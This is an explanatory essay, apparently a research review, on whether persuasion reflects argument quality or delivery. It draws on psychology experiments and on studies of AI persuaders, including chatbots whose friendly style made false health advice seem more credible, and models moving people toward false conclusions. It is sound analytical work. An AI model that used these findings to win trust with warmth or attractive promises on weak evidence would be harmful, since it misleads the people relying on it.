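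*Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (Lauscher, Ng and colleagues, 2020) tried a simpler version. Its expert raters, who had advanced degrees in linguistics, found the 15 dimensions hard to tell apart, so the researchers kept only the three main ones and overall quality. They compared the experts' average scores with those of crowd workers. Agreement was 0.42 for cogency and 0.52 for effectiveness on posts from a question-and-answer site, but only 0.14 and 0.11 on debate posts. Sarcasm caused some of the disagreements. Three experts read a post that seemed to mock censorship while defending it, and gave it 1, 5 and 2 out of 5 for effectiveness.

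The ratings also tend to rise and fall together. In the corpus that Wachsmuth and colleagues built, overall quality correlates most strongly with cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness, so posts that the experts considered persuasive also tended to score well overall. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) reports that, in a check on 100 arguments from another collection, overall quality correlated most with effectiveness. A later analysis found the same pattern across the whole collection, using scores predicted by a model. People who rate an argument's overall quality may therefore be judging its persuasiveness more than its logic. Lauscher and colleagues also found that their models predicted the ratings better when trained on all four scores together, as expected if the scores overlap.

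But a strong correlation doesn't prove that raters confuse the dimensions, because perfect raters could produce one too. If they scored the bridge campaign's letter and its plain note for cogency and style, the letter would score high on both and the note low on both, so the correlation would be 1. If the same raters also scored the plain memo and the polished flyer, the correlation would drop to 0. Ordinary debate posts may be more like the letter and the note, because people who reason carefully may also write well.

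A better test would be to give some raters the letter and others the memo, and compare only the cogency scores. Both messages give the same reasons, so if the letter consistently scores higher, style has affected how raters judge the logic. The effectiveness scores wouldn't help, because a better-written message may really be more persuasive.

The definitions also refer to the audience. Effectiveness is defined as persuasive success. Even for cogency, Wachsmuth and colleagues judge a premise by whether it is "rationally worthy of being believed by the target audience" rather than by its truth, which is often unclear. The word "rationally" keeps this from being a popularity score, but residents who haven't seen the inspection report could reasonably accept a premise that engineers would reject. According to *Towards a Perspectivist Turn*, ratings also vary with the raters' values, personality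 and life experience.

This problem remains when AI models are the raters. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), models compare pairs of arguments on the same topic along the same three dimensions. A model that chooses the more effective argument is still predicting which one would persuade people.

### Which standards keep persuasion out?

An argument's validity and the truth of its claims don't change with its audience. Neither does its likelihood ratio, provided that the probabilities come from evidence about how often studies like those it cites succeed and how the speaker chose them. If we use the listeners' own guesses instead, their mistakes affect the score. The score also depends on persuasion when dialogue rules require a concession to win, or when raters judge effectiveness or overall quality. Cogency ratings fall in between, since raters are meant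 to judge the reasons but may be swayed by the delivery.

None of the independent standards is enough alone. To judge the salesman's argument, we need a fact-checker to confirm that the favourable study exists, but we also need to know about the other nine studies. A human salesman can keep his search to himself, whereas a company testing an AI persuader can record which sources the model looked up before producing its argument, although that record won't show what the model had already learned in training.

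## Do people respond to the quality of an argument or to its delivery?

If listeners reliably preferred better reasons, a persuasion score would also be a rough measure of reasoning. Psychologists have tested this by giving people good and bad arguments from impressive and unimpressive speakers, then measuring whose minds change. They mostly find that people respond to both the reasons and the speaker. But many of the experiments are weak in how the researchers decided which arguments were good.

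### Two routes to persuasion

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed the *elaboration likelihood model*, in which what persuades people depends on how much they "elaborate", or think about the issue and the reasons on offer. People who elaborate a lot take the *central route*. They examine the arguments, and the message succeeds if it leaves them with mostly favourable thoughts. People who elaborate little take the *peripheral route*. They form an opinion without examining the arguments, relying on *cues* such as the speaker's expertise or likeability.

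How much people think about a message depends on their motivation and ability. According to O'Keefe's *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, people are more motivated when an issue affects them personally, and some people enjoy thinking more than others. They are better able to think when they already know something about the subject and nothing distracts them. A retired welder whose grandchild takes the school bus over the old bridge would probably read the engineer's figures in the letter closely. A visitor glancing at the same letter in a noisy café might notice only that it quotes an engineer.

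The two routes are the ends of a scale, and most people fall somewhere between them. In Petty and Cacioppo's model, cues matter less as people think more. In the heuristic-systematic model, a rival theory by the psychologist Shelly Chaiken, the effects of arguments and cues can add up, so a careful reader might respond to both the girder measurements and the engineer's title.

The route by which people are persuaded may also affect how long a new opinion lasts. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, cite a review which concluded that opinions formed by the central route, through careful thought about the arguments, tend to last longer and predict behaviour better. Two messages with the same immediate effect could therefore have different effects weeks later. A lasting change would suggest that people had thought about the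 message, but not that it was well argued, since people can think hard about a bad argument and still accept it.

### The comprehensive-exam experiment

The same paper reports a classic test of the model. As a cover story, the researchers told 145 students at the University of Missouri that the new chancellor was looking for policy ideas, and asked them to rate recorded policy statements for broadcast quality. Each student sat in a separate cubicle and heard, over headphones, the same man argue that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate. The researchers then asked the students how much they agreed.

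The experiment varied three things. Half the students heard that the exam might start the next year, so they would have to take it themselves, and the other half heard that it might start in ten years. Half heard that the recording was based on a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor, and the other half heard that a class at a local high school had written the report. Half heard eight "strong" arguments with statistics and data, such as the claim that these exams had reversed a decline in achievement scores at other universities. The other half heard eight "weak" arguments that relied more on opinions and examples, such as a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. Both versions were the same length.

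The table shows each group's average agreement, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers were spread) above or below the overall average.

| | Strong arguments, expert source | Strong arguments, high-school source | Weak arguments, expert source | Weak arguments, high-school source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Exam in ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

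Among students who might have to take the exam, the strong arguments were more persuasive than the weak ones by about 1.1 standard deviations, while the expert source was more persuasive than the high-school class by only about 0.1. When the exam was ten years away, argument quality made a difference of about 0.3 and the source about 0.7. Only the differences of 1.1 and 0.7 were statistically significant.

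A control group of 18 students who heard no recording averaged −0.18. Only two groups were clearly more in favour of the proposal than the control group, and both had heard strong arguments for an exam that could affect them. Three of the four groups that heard weak arguments scored slightly below the control group. Those differences were not significant, but the weak arguments may have put some students off the exam rather than merely failing to persuade them.

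Remembering the arguments didn't seem to be what persuaded the students. They recalled more of the strong arguments than the weak ones, 4.2 compared with 3.2 on average. But among students who had heard the same arguments, those who remembered more didn't agree with the proposal any more than the others did. Petty and colleagues conclude that how people evaluate arguments matters more than whether they memorize them.

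The arguments also affected what students thought of the speaker. On a scale from 1 to 11, they rated his qualifications at 7.6 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones. The stated source made a smaller difference, with ratings of 6.8 for the Carnegie Commission and 5.7 for the high-school class. So if a survey finds that people trusted a persuader who changed their minds, the trust may have come from the arguments. The experiment compares the effects of arguments and reputation, but it doesn't test fluency or warmth, because every student heard the same voice.

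Other researchers have also found that argument quality matters more to people who think more about a message. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* describes a 1983 experiment in which people read a magazine advertisement for an invented product. Those who expected to soon choose such a product responded to the quality of the advertisement's claims, while the rest responded to whether a celebrity endorsed the product. The article also reports that Carpenter's (2015) meta-analysis of 134 effects broadly confirmed the model's main prediction that argument quality has more influence on people who think more.

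But people can care about an issue without wanting to weigh the evidence. One resident may care about the bridge because she drives over it every day, and another because his grandfather built it. In a meta-analysis, Johnson and Eagly found that the effect of involvement on persuasion depends on the kind of involvement.

### More arguments or better ones

Petty and colleagues (1981) gave every student eight arguments because an earlier experiment had varied the number. Chaiken (1980) had compared how people responded to a speaker's likeability and to the number of arguments. In her second experiment, people with little at stake were significantly more persuaded by one argument from a likeable speaker than by five from an unlikeable one, while people with more at stake leaned slightly the other way. Petty and colleagues pointed out that this may not show that people with more at stake attend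 to content, because someone who wasn't following the arguments could still notice that there were a lot of them.

Petty and Cacioppo found in 1984 that people who were apparently relying on simple rules agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three, as Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) describe in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*. These people seem to have assumed that a longer case is a better one. For involved people, the effect of adding arguments depended on how good the arguments were.

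The effect doesn't always appear. In *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, the researchers again compared nine arguments with three, this time of moderate quality. They made the issue matter by letting some students vote on the questions for their own final exam. Neither the number of arguments nor the students' involvement had a significant overall effect.

Adding clearly weak arguments to a strong one can even make the strong one less persuasive. *The paradox of argument strength* reports this effect in four experiments, on topics including railway construction and a full-body health check. The paper suggests that it occurs because people average arguments instead of adding them up. Suppose a resident rates the engineer's measurements 8 out of 10 as a reason to close the bridge, and the bridge's ugliness 2 out of 10. If she adds the scores, mentioning the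 ugliness raises the total from 8 to 10, but if she averages them, it lowers the result from 8 to 5.

A persuader who gives many reasons should do well with listeners who count them and badly with listeners who judge them together. This matters for AI systems, which can produce dozens of checkable claims in one conversation. Counting is sometimes reasonable, since nine independent inspections are better evidence than three. But nine rewordings of one inspection are not, and a listener who only counts can't distinguish the two cases.

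### What made the strong arguments strong?

Petty and Cacioppo chose their arguments with a pretest in which people thought about a large set of arguments and wrote down what came to mind. Arguments that produced mostly favourable thoughts went into the strong message, and those that produced mostly objections went into the weak one. Nobody checked the logic or the facts, so *argument strength* in this kind of research describes how pretest readers reacted.

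The main finding is partly circular, because the researchers picked arguments that people like when they think about them, then found that people who think about them like them. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) quotes O'Keefe's comparison of the finding to an announcement that "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried". O'Keefe asks what researchers would say if strong arguments failed to persuade people who were thinking hard. They would probably conclude that the arguments weren't strong after all, or that the people weren't really thinking. If they can always say this, no result could count against the claim.

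The way researchers measure thinking is a second source of circularity. Simply Psychology points out that they rarely measure it directly. When argument quality makes a difference, they often infer that people thought hard, but the amount of thinking is supposed to explain that difference. Carpenter's meta-analysis can't remove these problems by combining more experiments if researchers chose the messages in those experiments in the same way.

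The 1981 experiment still shows that the same recording can be more or less persuasive depending on whether the issue affects the listener, because the pretest guaranteed very little about how students would respond when the exam was ten years away, or about when they would follow the Carnegie Commission. The experiment doesn't show that listeners who think hard can recognize good reasoning, because a popular fallacy would have passed the pretest and gone into the strong message.

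People also tend to have more favourable thoughts about a conclusion they already accept. Psychologists call it *belief bias* when people judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. A resident who is already sure that the bridge is dangerous may accept the argument "The town closes dangerous bridges, and the town is closing this bridge, so this bridge must be dangerous." The argument is invalid because the town could have other reasons for closing a bridge. If most pretest readers responded as she did, researchers would label the argument strong, but they might label it weak if the readers were residents who want the bridge to stay open.

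O'Keefe accepts that Petty and Cacioppo's strong messages look better than the weak ones by ordinary standards. He thinks the most likely explanation of the findings is that better reasoning persuades people who pay attention. To test this, researchers need to judge the arguments by a standard that doesn't depend on the audience.

### Likely consequences and welcome ones

Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, noticed that the strong and weak messages could differ in two ways. Each argument presented a predicted consequence of the exam as a reason to introduce it. A listener can judge how probable that consequence is, based on the evidence, and how desirable it would be. Areni and Lutz call the first "argument strength" and the second "argument valence", but "strength" already has another meaning in this research, so *support* and *desirability*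 are simpler terms.

The exam messages show the difference. One of the strong arguments is that starting salaries would be higher, which most students would like. One of the weak ones is that parents would give more support, and another is that students would be more anxious. Areni and Lutz asked people to judge both how desirable these outcomes were and how well evidence supported the arguments. Participants saw a difference in desirability but none in evidence. They may have preferred the strong message because it described better outcomes, whether or not its evidence was better.

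*A Normative And Empirical Approach* had two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, evaluate 18 of Petty and Cacioppo's arguments, half strong and half weak, using a standard list of critical questions. For example, one strong argument was that average grades rose by 31% at Duke University after it introduced the exam, but by only 8% at comparable schools without one. The judges asked whether anything else might explain the rise and answered yes, because students might have stopped spending time on irrelevant subjects.

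About 90% of the judges' answers about the strong arguments were favourable and 3% unfavourable, against 71% and 25% for the weak arguments. The strong arguments had fewer faults in both support and desirability. So the arguments rated strong in the pretest were also better by an independent standard, and Areni and Lutz's participants had apparently missed the difference in support. But the judges saw no reason to doubt the rise in grades at Duke and took the figures as given. They may also have been influenced by how convincing the arguments sounded, which is a risk with any human raters.

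*The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* (2020) found a further problem with some of the weak arguments used in published experiments, which mentioned consequences that readers wouldn't care about, or wouldn't want at all. For example, telling students that an exam will make them anxious gives them a reason to oppose it. If they then turn against the exam, they have understood the argument, and we learn little from the experiment about how people respond to weak reasons in favour of something.

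### Do readers notice missing support?

The 2002 study went on to test support on its own. Sixty students at the University of Nijmegen read a proposal for an oral final exam. Every version promised better grades, better teachers and higher starting salaries. In the weak versions, the researchers damaged the evidence for each promise:

- Grades had risen by 34% at a university that introduced the exam, but the university had also replaced all its lectures with small-group tutorials in the same period.
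- A teacher, instead of the Ministry of Education, vouched for the improvement in teachers.
- The evidence on salaries came from a single hotel and catering school, instead of two universities.

The weaker evidence made no detectable difference to the students' opinions, even when the exam was coming to their own university the next year. Only 15 students read each of the four versions, which combined strong or weak evidence with an exam at their own university or another one, so the experiment could easily have missed a small or moderate effect. The Nijmegen researchers also asked the students to write down their thoughts, and only 2 of the 302 favourable or unfavourable thoughts mentioned any of the planted weaknesses. This suggests most students didn't notice them, although some may have noticed and not written it down.

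In *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken then separately varied how desirable a text's promised consequences were and how well they were supported. More desirable consequences made the texts more persuasive, but better support again made no difference. Contrary to the model, this held whether or not people were highly involved. Hustinx and colleagues suggest that readers find it harder to tell whether a consequence is well supported than whether it is attractive.

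People can reasonably care about desirability. Suppose a student rates the value of higher pay at 10 and of more support from her parents at 1. If the exam has a 30% chance of raising her pay and a 90% chance of making her parents more supportive, the expected benefits are 0.3 × 10 = 3 and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. She is right to give more weight to pay, even though the evidence for it is worse. But if she learns that the chance of higher pay is only 15%, she should halve the weight she gives it. The students in Nijmegen had been given a similar reason to lower their estimates, but hardly any mentioned it.

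People are better at telling strong arguments from weak ones when asked to judge them. In *Arguing about desirable consequences*, Hoeken, Timmers and Schellens (2012) asked 235 people with no training in argumentation to rate 30 claims, each supported by an argument from analogy, authority or consequences. Some of the arguments contained deliberate faults, and most types of fault, though not all, made people less willing to accept the claim. In interviews by Schellens, Šorm and colleagues, people explaining why one argument was stronger than another also used several criteria that informal logicians recommend.

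The difference may lie in the task. Someone who compares two short arguments and has to explain her choice will look for faults, while someone reading a leaflet about a new exam may think about the exam rather than the argument. If so, people can recognize poor support better than their everyday reactions suggest, and a persuasion experiment that doesn't prompt them to look for faults will mostly measure the everyday reaction. A persuader could then often succeed by promising attractive things on weak evidence.

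### Does good practice pay?

Researchers can vary one good argumentative practice at a time instead of labelling whole messages as strong or weak. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) brings together O'Keefe's meta-analyses of experiments that did this. The average effects are correlations, where 0 means the practice made no difference. In the last column of the table, we convert them into points on a 0 to 100 agreement scale, assuming two groups of equal size and a standard deviation of 25 points.

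| What the persuader does | Number of studies | Correlation with persuasion | Approximate effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the conclusion openly | 17 | 0.10 | 5 |
| States the conclusion in more detail | 18 | 0.10 | 5 |
| Names the sources of information | 13 | 0.07 | 3.5 |
| Sets out the supporting arguments more fully | 18 | 0.14 | 7 |
| Raises opposing arguments and refutes them | 42 | 0.08 | 4 |
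| Raises opposing arguments without refuting them | 65 | −0.05 | −2.5 |

Most of these habits make a message slightly more persuasive, so honest persuaders usually don't have to choose between arguing well and winning. In its letter, the bridge campaign admits the ambulance delay and the possible repair and answers both, which should make the letter slightly more persuasive than a version that leaves them out.

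The last row is less comforting. If the campaigners had no answer to the point about the repair, they would be more persuasive if they kept quiet about it than if they admitted it. Listeners reward persuaders for answering an objection but not for mentioning one they can't answer, which gives a persuader with a weak case a reason to leave objections out.

The figures also aren't evidence that listeners can tell a good answer from a bad one, because a persuader can use all six habits while saying something false. For example, a message that names its sources is more persuasive, but most of the experiments on this used sources that people would respect, and a dishonest persuader could invent some.

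### How delivery affects thinking

Delivery can change people's minds by changing how they think about the reasons in an argument. Petty and colleagues describe an experiment on rhetorical questions, such as "Would you put your own child on that bus?" The questions made people think more about the message when the issue didn't affect them much, but interfered with their thinking when it did affect them and they were already thinking about the message.

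According to Simply Psychology, distraction makes a strong message less persuasive by interrupting listeners' favourable thoughts, but it can make a weak message more persuasive by interrupting their objections. In a 2003 experiment, Briñol and Petty asked people to nod or shake their heads while listening to arguments about campus identity cards, supposedly to test the headphones. Nodding made strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so. They proposed that nodding made people more confident in whatever they were already thinking.

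Because of this, a given feature of delivery may not have one fixed effect on persuasion. A lively opening that makes people read closely would help the campaign's letter, which includes an engineer's figures, but could hurt the plain note, whose only reason is that another old bridge fell down.

In other cases, delivery seems to raise trust regardless of what the speaker says. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar on health advice from an AI chatbot. The researchers told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a list, received an answer that contained false information, and rated the chatbot's credibility. Some answers were highly conversational and others less so.

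People found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational, even when the claim was absurd, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Liao and Sundar attribute this to friendly conversation weakening people's usual assumption that machines lack intuition and a human touch. Sundar adds that a conversational answer seems tailored to the person's question.

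The researchers also tested ways of making people more careful. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a button to check the answer before continuing, some could click it if they wished, and some had none of these. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked. Nearly half of those given the choice did so. They may have been more doubtful to begin with, so the compulsory button is a better test of whether checking makes people more sceptical.

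The result shows that friendly delivery can make false advice more credible. All the advice was wrong, so the result doesn't show whether a conversational style would raise the credibility of correct advice by as much or more. If the style raised trust in both equally, people would accept more good and bad advice but would be no worse at telling them apart. The ratings also measure only credibility, so they don't show whether people would act on the advice, for example by giving up chemotherapy.

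### When it is reasonable to follow a cue

O'Keefe argues that it is not irrational for people to rely on cues. Nobody has time to examine every argument, and it would not be sensible to put as much thought into choosing a chocolate bar as into choosing a career. Trusting an apparent expert is often the best a non-specialist can do. Going along with a general consensus can be sensible too, because some of the people who share it may have looked into the matter. These rules of thumb sometimes lead to mistakes, but so does careful analysis.

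Some critics of the elaboration likelihood model deny that cues and arguments are different kinds of thing. Kruglanski and Thompson, as summarized by Simply Psychology, say that both are evidence. In the early experiments, the arguments were longer and more complicated than the cues, so people who weren't thinking much used the cues because they were easier to use. If the cue is an expert's résumé several pages long, only people who are thinking hard respond to it. On this view, "She is a bridge engineer" is a reason to believe what she says about girders, and a listener who relies on it is reasoning, even if only briefly.

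A cue such as a confident tone is evidence for a claim only if it accompanies true claims more often than false ones. If a colleague sounds certain 80% of the time when she is right and 40% of the time when she is wrong, her certainty has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2, and a listener at 50% should move to about 67%. If a chatbot sounds certain 90% of the time whether it is right or wrong, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, and the listener should stay at 50%. A listener who responds to the chatbot as they would to the colleague will move 17 percentage points for no good reason, even though the same response to the colleague would be justified.

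Conversational warmth raises the same problem. If friendlier chatbots were also more accurate, their friendliness would be some evidence that they were right, at least until the developers of worse chatbots copied it. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, the friendlier answers were as wrong as the others, so the extra trust was misplaced. But the participants had only one conversation and no record of past answers from which to learn that the friendlier answers were no more accurate.

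People can also give a cue too little weight. In the 1981 experiment, the students who might have to take the exam were almost equally persuaded by strong arguments from the Carnegie Commission and from a high-school class. Those arguments relied on statistics that the students couldn't check during the experiment, and a national commission is more likely to get such figures right. The students may have thought the source made little difference, since they rated the class as only slightly less qualified. But if they were concentrating on the arguments, they ignored one of the few facts that could have helped them judge whether the statistics were accurate.

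## Which experiments can tell the effect of reasoning from the effect of style?

People who reason carefully often write well too, so a message may persuade because of its reasoning, its style or both. Researchers have five main ways to separate the two effects. They can test every combination of good and bad reasoning with plain and polished style, have one persuader argue for both true and false conclusions, remove one element from a message, adjust statistically for features such as length, or score each text separately for persuasion and reasoning. These methods answer different questions and have different weaknesses.

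### Every combination of reasoning and style

The bridge campaign's four messages would form a *crossed* design, in which good and bad reasoning each appear in both styles. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns residents to read one of the messages or an unrelated notice, and finds these persuasive effects, in percentage points.

| | Plain | Polished | Gain from polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well reasoned | 8 (memo) | 11 (letter) | 3 |
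| Badly reasoned | 3 (note) | 9 (flyer) | 6 |
| Gain from good reasoning | 5 | 2 | |

Good reasoning adds 5 points to a plain message and 2 to a polished one, an average of 3.5. Polish adds 3 points to a well-reasoned message and 6 to a badly reasoned one, an average of 4.5. Style seems to matter slightly more, but these averages give plain and polished messages equal weight. If 90% of the messages in town were polished, the average gain from good reasoning would be 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3 points.

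We also can't say what percentage of the effect belongs to style, because the answer depends on whether style or reasoning is improved first, and neither order is more correct. The letter beats the note by 8 points. If the campaigners start from the note and improve its reasoning first, they gain 5 points, and polishing the style then adds 3, which is 37.5% of the total. If they polish the style first, they gain 6 points from it, which is 75%.

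When the gain from reasoning depends on the style, statisticians call this an *interaction*, and it is hard to measure. If each group's average has a standard error of 1 point, the average gains of 3.5 points from reasoning and 4.5 from style also have standard errors of 1. But the 3-point difference between the gain from reasoning in unpolished text (5) and in polished text (2) has a standard error of 2. The researcher could be confident that both reasoning and style matter, but not that good reasoning matters less in polished text.

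Showing each person several messages makes the estimates more precise because it cancels out some of the differences between people. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 7,996 readers each saw four paragraphs on different political propositions, one for each combination of human or AI writing and low or high distortion of the writer's view. They also saw a paragraph on an unrelated topic, such as coral reefs or lighthouses.

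### When a change of style changes the reasons

Comparing the letter with the memo measures the effect of style only if both give the same reasons. Researchers often ask an AI model to rewrite a text in another style, but the model may change more than the style.

Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, had AI models add emotional language to short arguments that all contained a fallacy. Human checkers judged that the flawed reasoning survived in 89% of the rewrites they examined. The researchers dropped one technique, "vivid language", because it often disrupted the reasoning. In the main experiment, readers labelled about 91% of the original arguments fallacious, compared with 86% of the emotional versions, but rated the emotional versions only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing. Every argument was fallacious, so the experiment covers only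 the bottom row of the table above. It can't show whether emotional language would have a larger effect on how convincing readers find good arguments, or whether it would also make readers less likely to mislabel good arguments as fallacious.

Asking a model for a different tone can even change whether it answers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), asking models to be less assertive raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. A comparison of those models' confident and hesitant responses would therefore partly be a comparison of answers with refusals.

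Researchers can ask people to check whether a change in style also changed an argument's content. For *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025), crowd workers compared 50 arguments with versions in which an AI model had added or removed emotion. They rated the similarity of content at 4.5 out of 5 on average, where 4 meant minor differences and 5 meant identical content. But raters might count a change from "the girders may fail" to "the girders will fail" as minor, and that change could be what persuades the reader.

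In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) suggest rewriting the text twice. They study reward models, AI systems that score answers as a stand-in for human preferences. A language model that makes a film review more positive tends to correct its spelling too, so comparing the rewrite with the original measures both changes. If the model then makes the positive version negative again, both rewrites have correct spelling, and comparing them mostly measures the effect of tone. In the bridge example, a model would polish the memo and then turn the result back into plain prose, and the researcher would compare the two rewrites. This works if the side effects are the same in both directions and their influence doesn't depend on the style. The first condition would fail if, for example, the model exaggerated the rust when polishing the memo and toned it down when simplifying it.

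Readers may infer different things from two texts that contain the same facts. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, found that calling an imaginary country "a democracy" changes where people think it is. Residents who read the polished letter may likewise assume that more engineers inspected the bridge. Dafoe and colleagues recommend *placebo tests*, which ask about something the change shouldn't affect. The researcher could ask how many engineers inspected the bridge. If the letter's readers give a higher number than the memo's, the polish has changed their beliefs about the facts. Stating the number in both texts would make that belief and closely related ones the same in both groups, but not other beliefs.

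Experiments on speech can vary the delivery while keeping the words the same. *A Framework for Studying Causal Effects of Speech Style* (Damann, Knox and Lucas, 2024) compares catchphrases that US presidential candidates repeated in several speeches, sometimes with energy and sometimes flatly. It also tests nearly 1,000 recordings made with voice actors and editing software. Software can change pitch alone but can't easily reproduce the way real speakers vary their voices, while actors sound natural but change several features of their voices at once. These methods therefore separate delivery from words more easily than they separate one part of delivery from another.

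Experiments can also change the reasoning and keep the style the same. *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026) tests faithful and inaccurate restatements of an opponent's view, and concludes that following the standards of good discussion may make a speaker less persuasive.

### Testing many messages instead of one

A result from one letter and one memo, even a perfectly matched pair, may not generalize, because polish might do nothing for another campaign. To learn about a kind of message in general, researchers need many examples of it.

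Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021), in *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, chose 14 rhetorical elements common in British politics, such as appeals to expertise, cost-benefit arguments, metaphors and attacks on opponents' motives. For each element, they wrote or adapted one argument for and one against each of 12 policies, for a total of 336 arguments. In June 2019, 3,317 people each saw pairs of arguments on four policies and said which argument in each pair was more persuasive. Since every element appeared on both sides of every policy, no element could seem persuasive just because the researchers had paired it with popular causes.

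Appeals to expertise did best on average, and metaphors and personal attacks did worst, though the researchers put the probability that appeals to expertise were really the strongest at only 53%. Arguments that used the same element differed in persuasiveness much more than the averages for each element did. For example, comparisons with other countries were among the most persuasive arguments for nationalising the railways but among the weakest for closing large shops on Boxing Day, so a researcher who tested only one of those policies would have drawn the wrong general conclusion.

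Blumenau and Lauderdale then checked whether other features of the arguments explained the results. They examined seven, including readability and emotional language, and only length had a clear effect. People found longer arguments somewhat more persuasive. Adjusting for these features barely changed the differences between the elements.

People's opinions about which arguments are persuasive may be wrong, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 6,600 new participants. Some read the strongest arguments for a policy alongside the weakest arguments against it, and others read the weakest arguments for it alongside the strongest against. Support for a sugar tax was 19 percentage points higher in the first group. Across the 12 policies, larger differences in argument strength in the first experiment predicted larger differences in opinion in the second.

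This design crosses rhetorical elements with policies, not reasoning with style. Nobody judged how well each argument supported its conclusion, and the type of element doesn't establish this, since an appeal to expertise can cite the wrong expert. Each argument also used only one element, so Blumenau and Lauderdale couldn't test whether, for example, a metaphor helps more when it accompanies expert evidence. A researcher would need matched sets of four messages on many topics to measure the interaction in the bridge example reliably. Advertising seems similarly unpredictable. Hewitt et al. (2024) analysed tests of 617 political advertisements on more than 500,000 people and found that common theories of what makes an advertisement persuasive were of limited use in predicting which ones worked.

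### Arguing for true and false conclusions

A researcher can also keep the persuader the same and change which side it argues, using questions with known answers. People hear a case for either the true or the false answer, chosen at random. The *truth advantage* is how much further the persuader moves them toward its answer when that answer is true. Here are invented results for two AI models, in percentage points.

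| | True conclusions | False conclusions | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Model B | 11 | 2 | 9 |

A test that used only true conclusions would show a 1-point difference between the models, even though model A moves people 4.5 times as far as model B towards false conclusions. Averaging the two columns gives 10.5 for A and 6.5 for B, which makes B look less persuasive in general, although it is almost as persuasive as A when the conclusion is true.

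The truth advantage may have arisen because Model B found little evidence for the false conclusions, or because its listeners knew enough to resist them. Model B may also have refused many of the requests to argue for something false, which would lower its average even if it is nearly as persuasive as Model A when it does argue.

If model B refuses to argue for the most absurd claims, leaving out the refusals doesn't solve the problem, because the claims it does argue for are easier to defend. It would be better to find out in advance which claims both models will argue for, use only those in the experiment, and report the refusal rates separately.

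People's starting beliefs also affect the truth advantage. If residents start with an average confidence of 80 out of 100 in the true answer, a persuader arguing for it can add at most 20 points, while one arguing against it could remove up to 80. The truth advantage might then be small or negative even if people found the true case much more convincing.

The wording of the question can also influence people who tend to agree with whatever statement they see. Researchers can address this by using two opposite statements, as in *To Manipulate or Not* (2026), where AI models debate whether something has human or natural causes. The experiment runs 10 debates for each of 48 combinations of the position argued, two persuasion styles, two opposite wordings and different model pairings. The debaters being persuaded are AI models, so people may respond differently.

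Many political questions have no established correct answer. An engineer can measure whether a bridge's girders have rusted, but whether the town should close the bridge also depends on how much risk residents will accept to avoid slower ambulances. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the factual claims that AI models made about British political issues, but not the political conclusions. Researchers can use factual questions instead, but people may give up a mistaken belief about girders more easily than an opinion about closing the bridge.

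A true conclusion can also be defended with bad reasons. This design shows whether truth helps a persuader, but researchers still have to examine the arguments to find out whether truth helps by making better reasoning available.

### Taking out one ingredient

Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, propose providing or withholding a piece of information to learn how a message works. In the bridge example, polish adds 6 points to a badly reasoned message. A researcher who suspects that readers of the flyer assume an engineer has approved it could repeat the comparison and tell everyone that no engineer has seen either message. If polish now adds only 2 points, the other 4 depended on readers not knowing that no engineer had seen the message.

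Researchers can limit how many facts an AI persuader uses, ban facts altogether or ban false statements. But a model that can't use facts will either say less or fill the conversation with something else, such as anecdotes. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) kept the length the same by replacing an AI persuader's written-out thinking with meaningless filler. The filler persuaded other AI models more often as it grew from 20 to 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Length alone swayed those models, though most people would presumably stop reading a page of meaningless text.

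Another option is to supply the persuader with reasons. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), AI advocates argue legal cases before AI judges, with or without a summary of the arguments from the original case. In 14 of 20 setups, the judges were less persuadable when the advocates had the summary. It would have made no difference if only eloquence mattered, so this result suggests that legal content plays some part, although the effect was small.

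The separate effects of removing polish and removing good reasoning don't have to add up to the effect of removing both. Removing the polish from the campaign's letter lowers its effect by 3 points and removing the good reasoning lowers it by 2, but removing both lowers it by 8, because each partly makes up for the absence of the other. So if an AI model becomes only slightly less persuasive when researchers ban it from using facts, it may have switched to another method that works almost as well, and facts could still have accounted for much of its persuasive effect before the ban.

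### Adjusting for length or claim count

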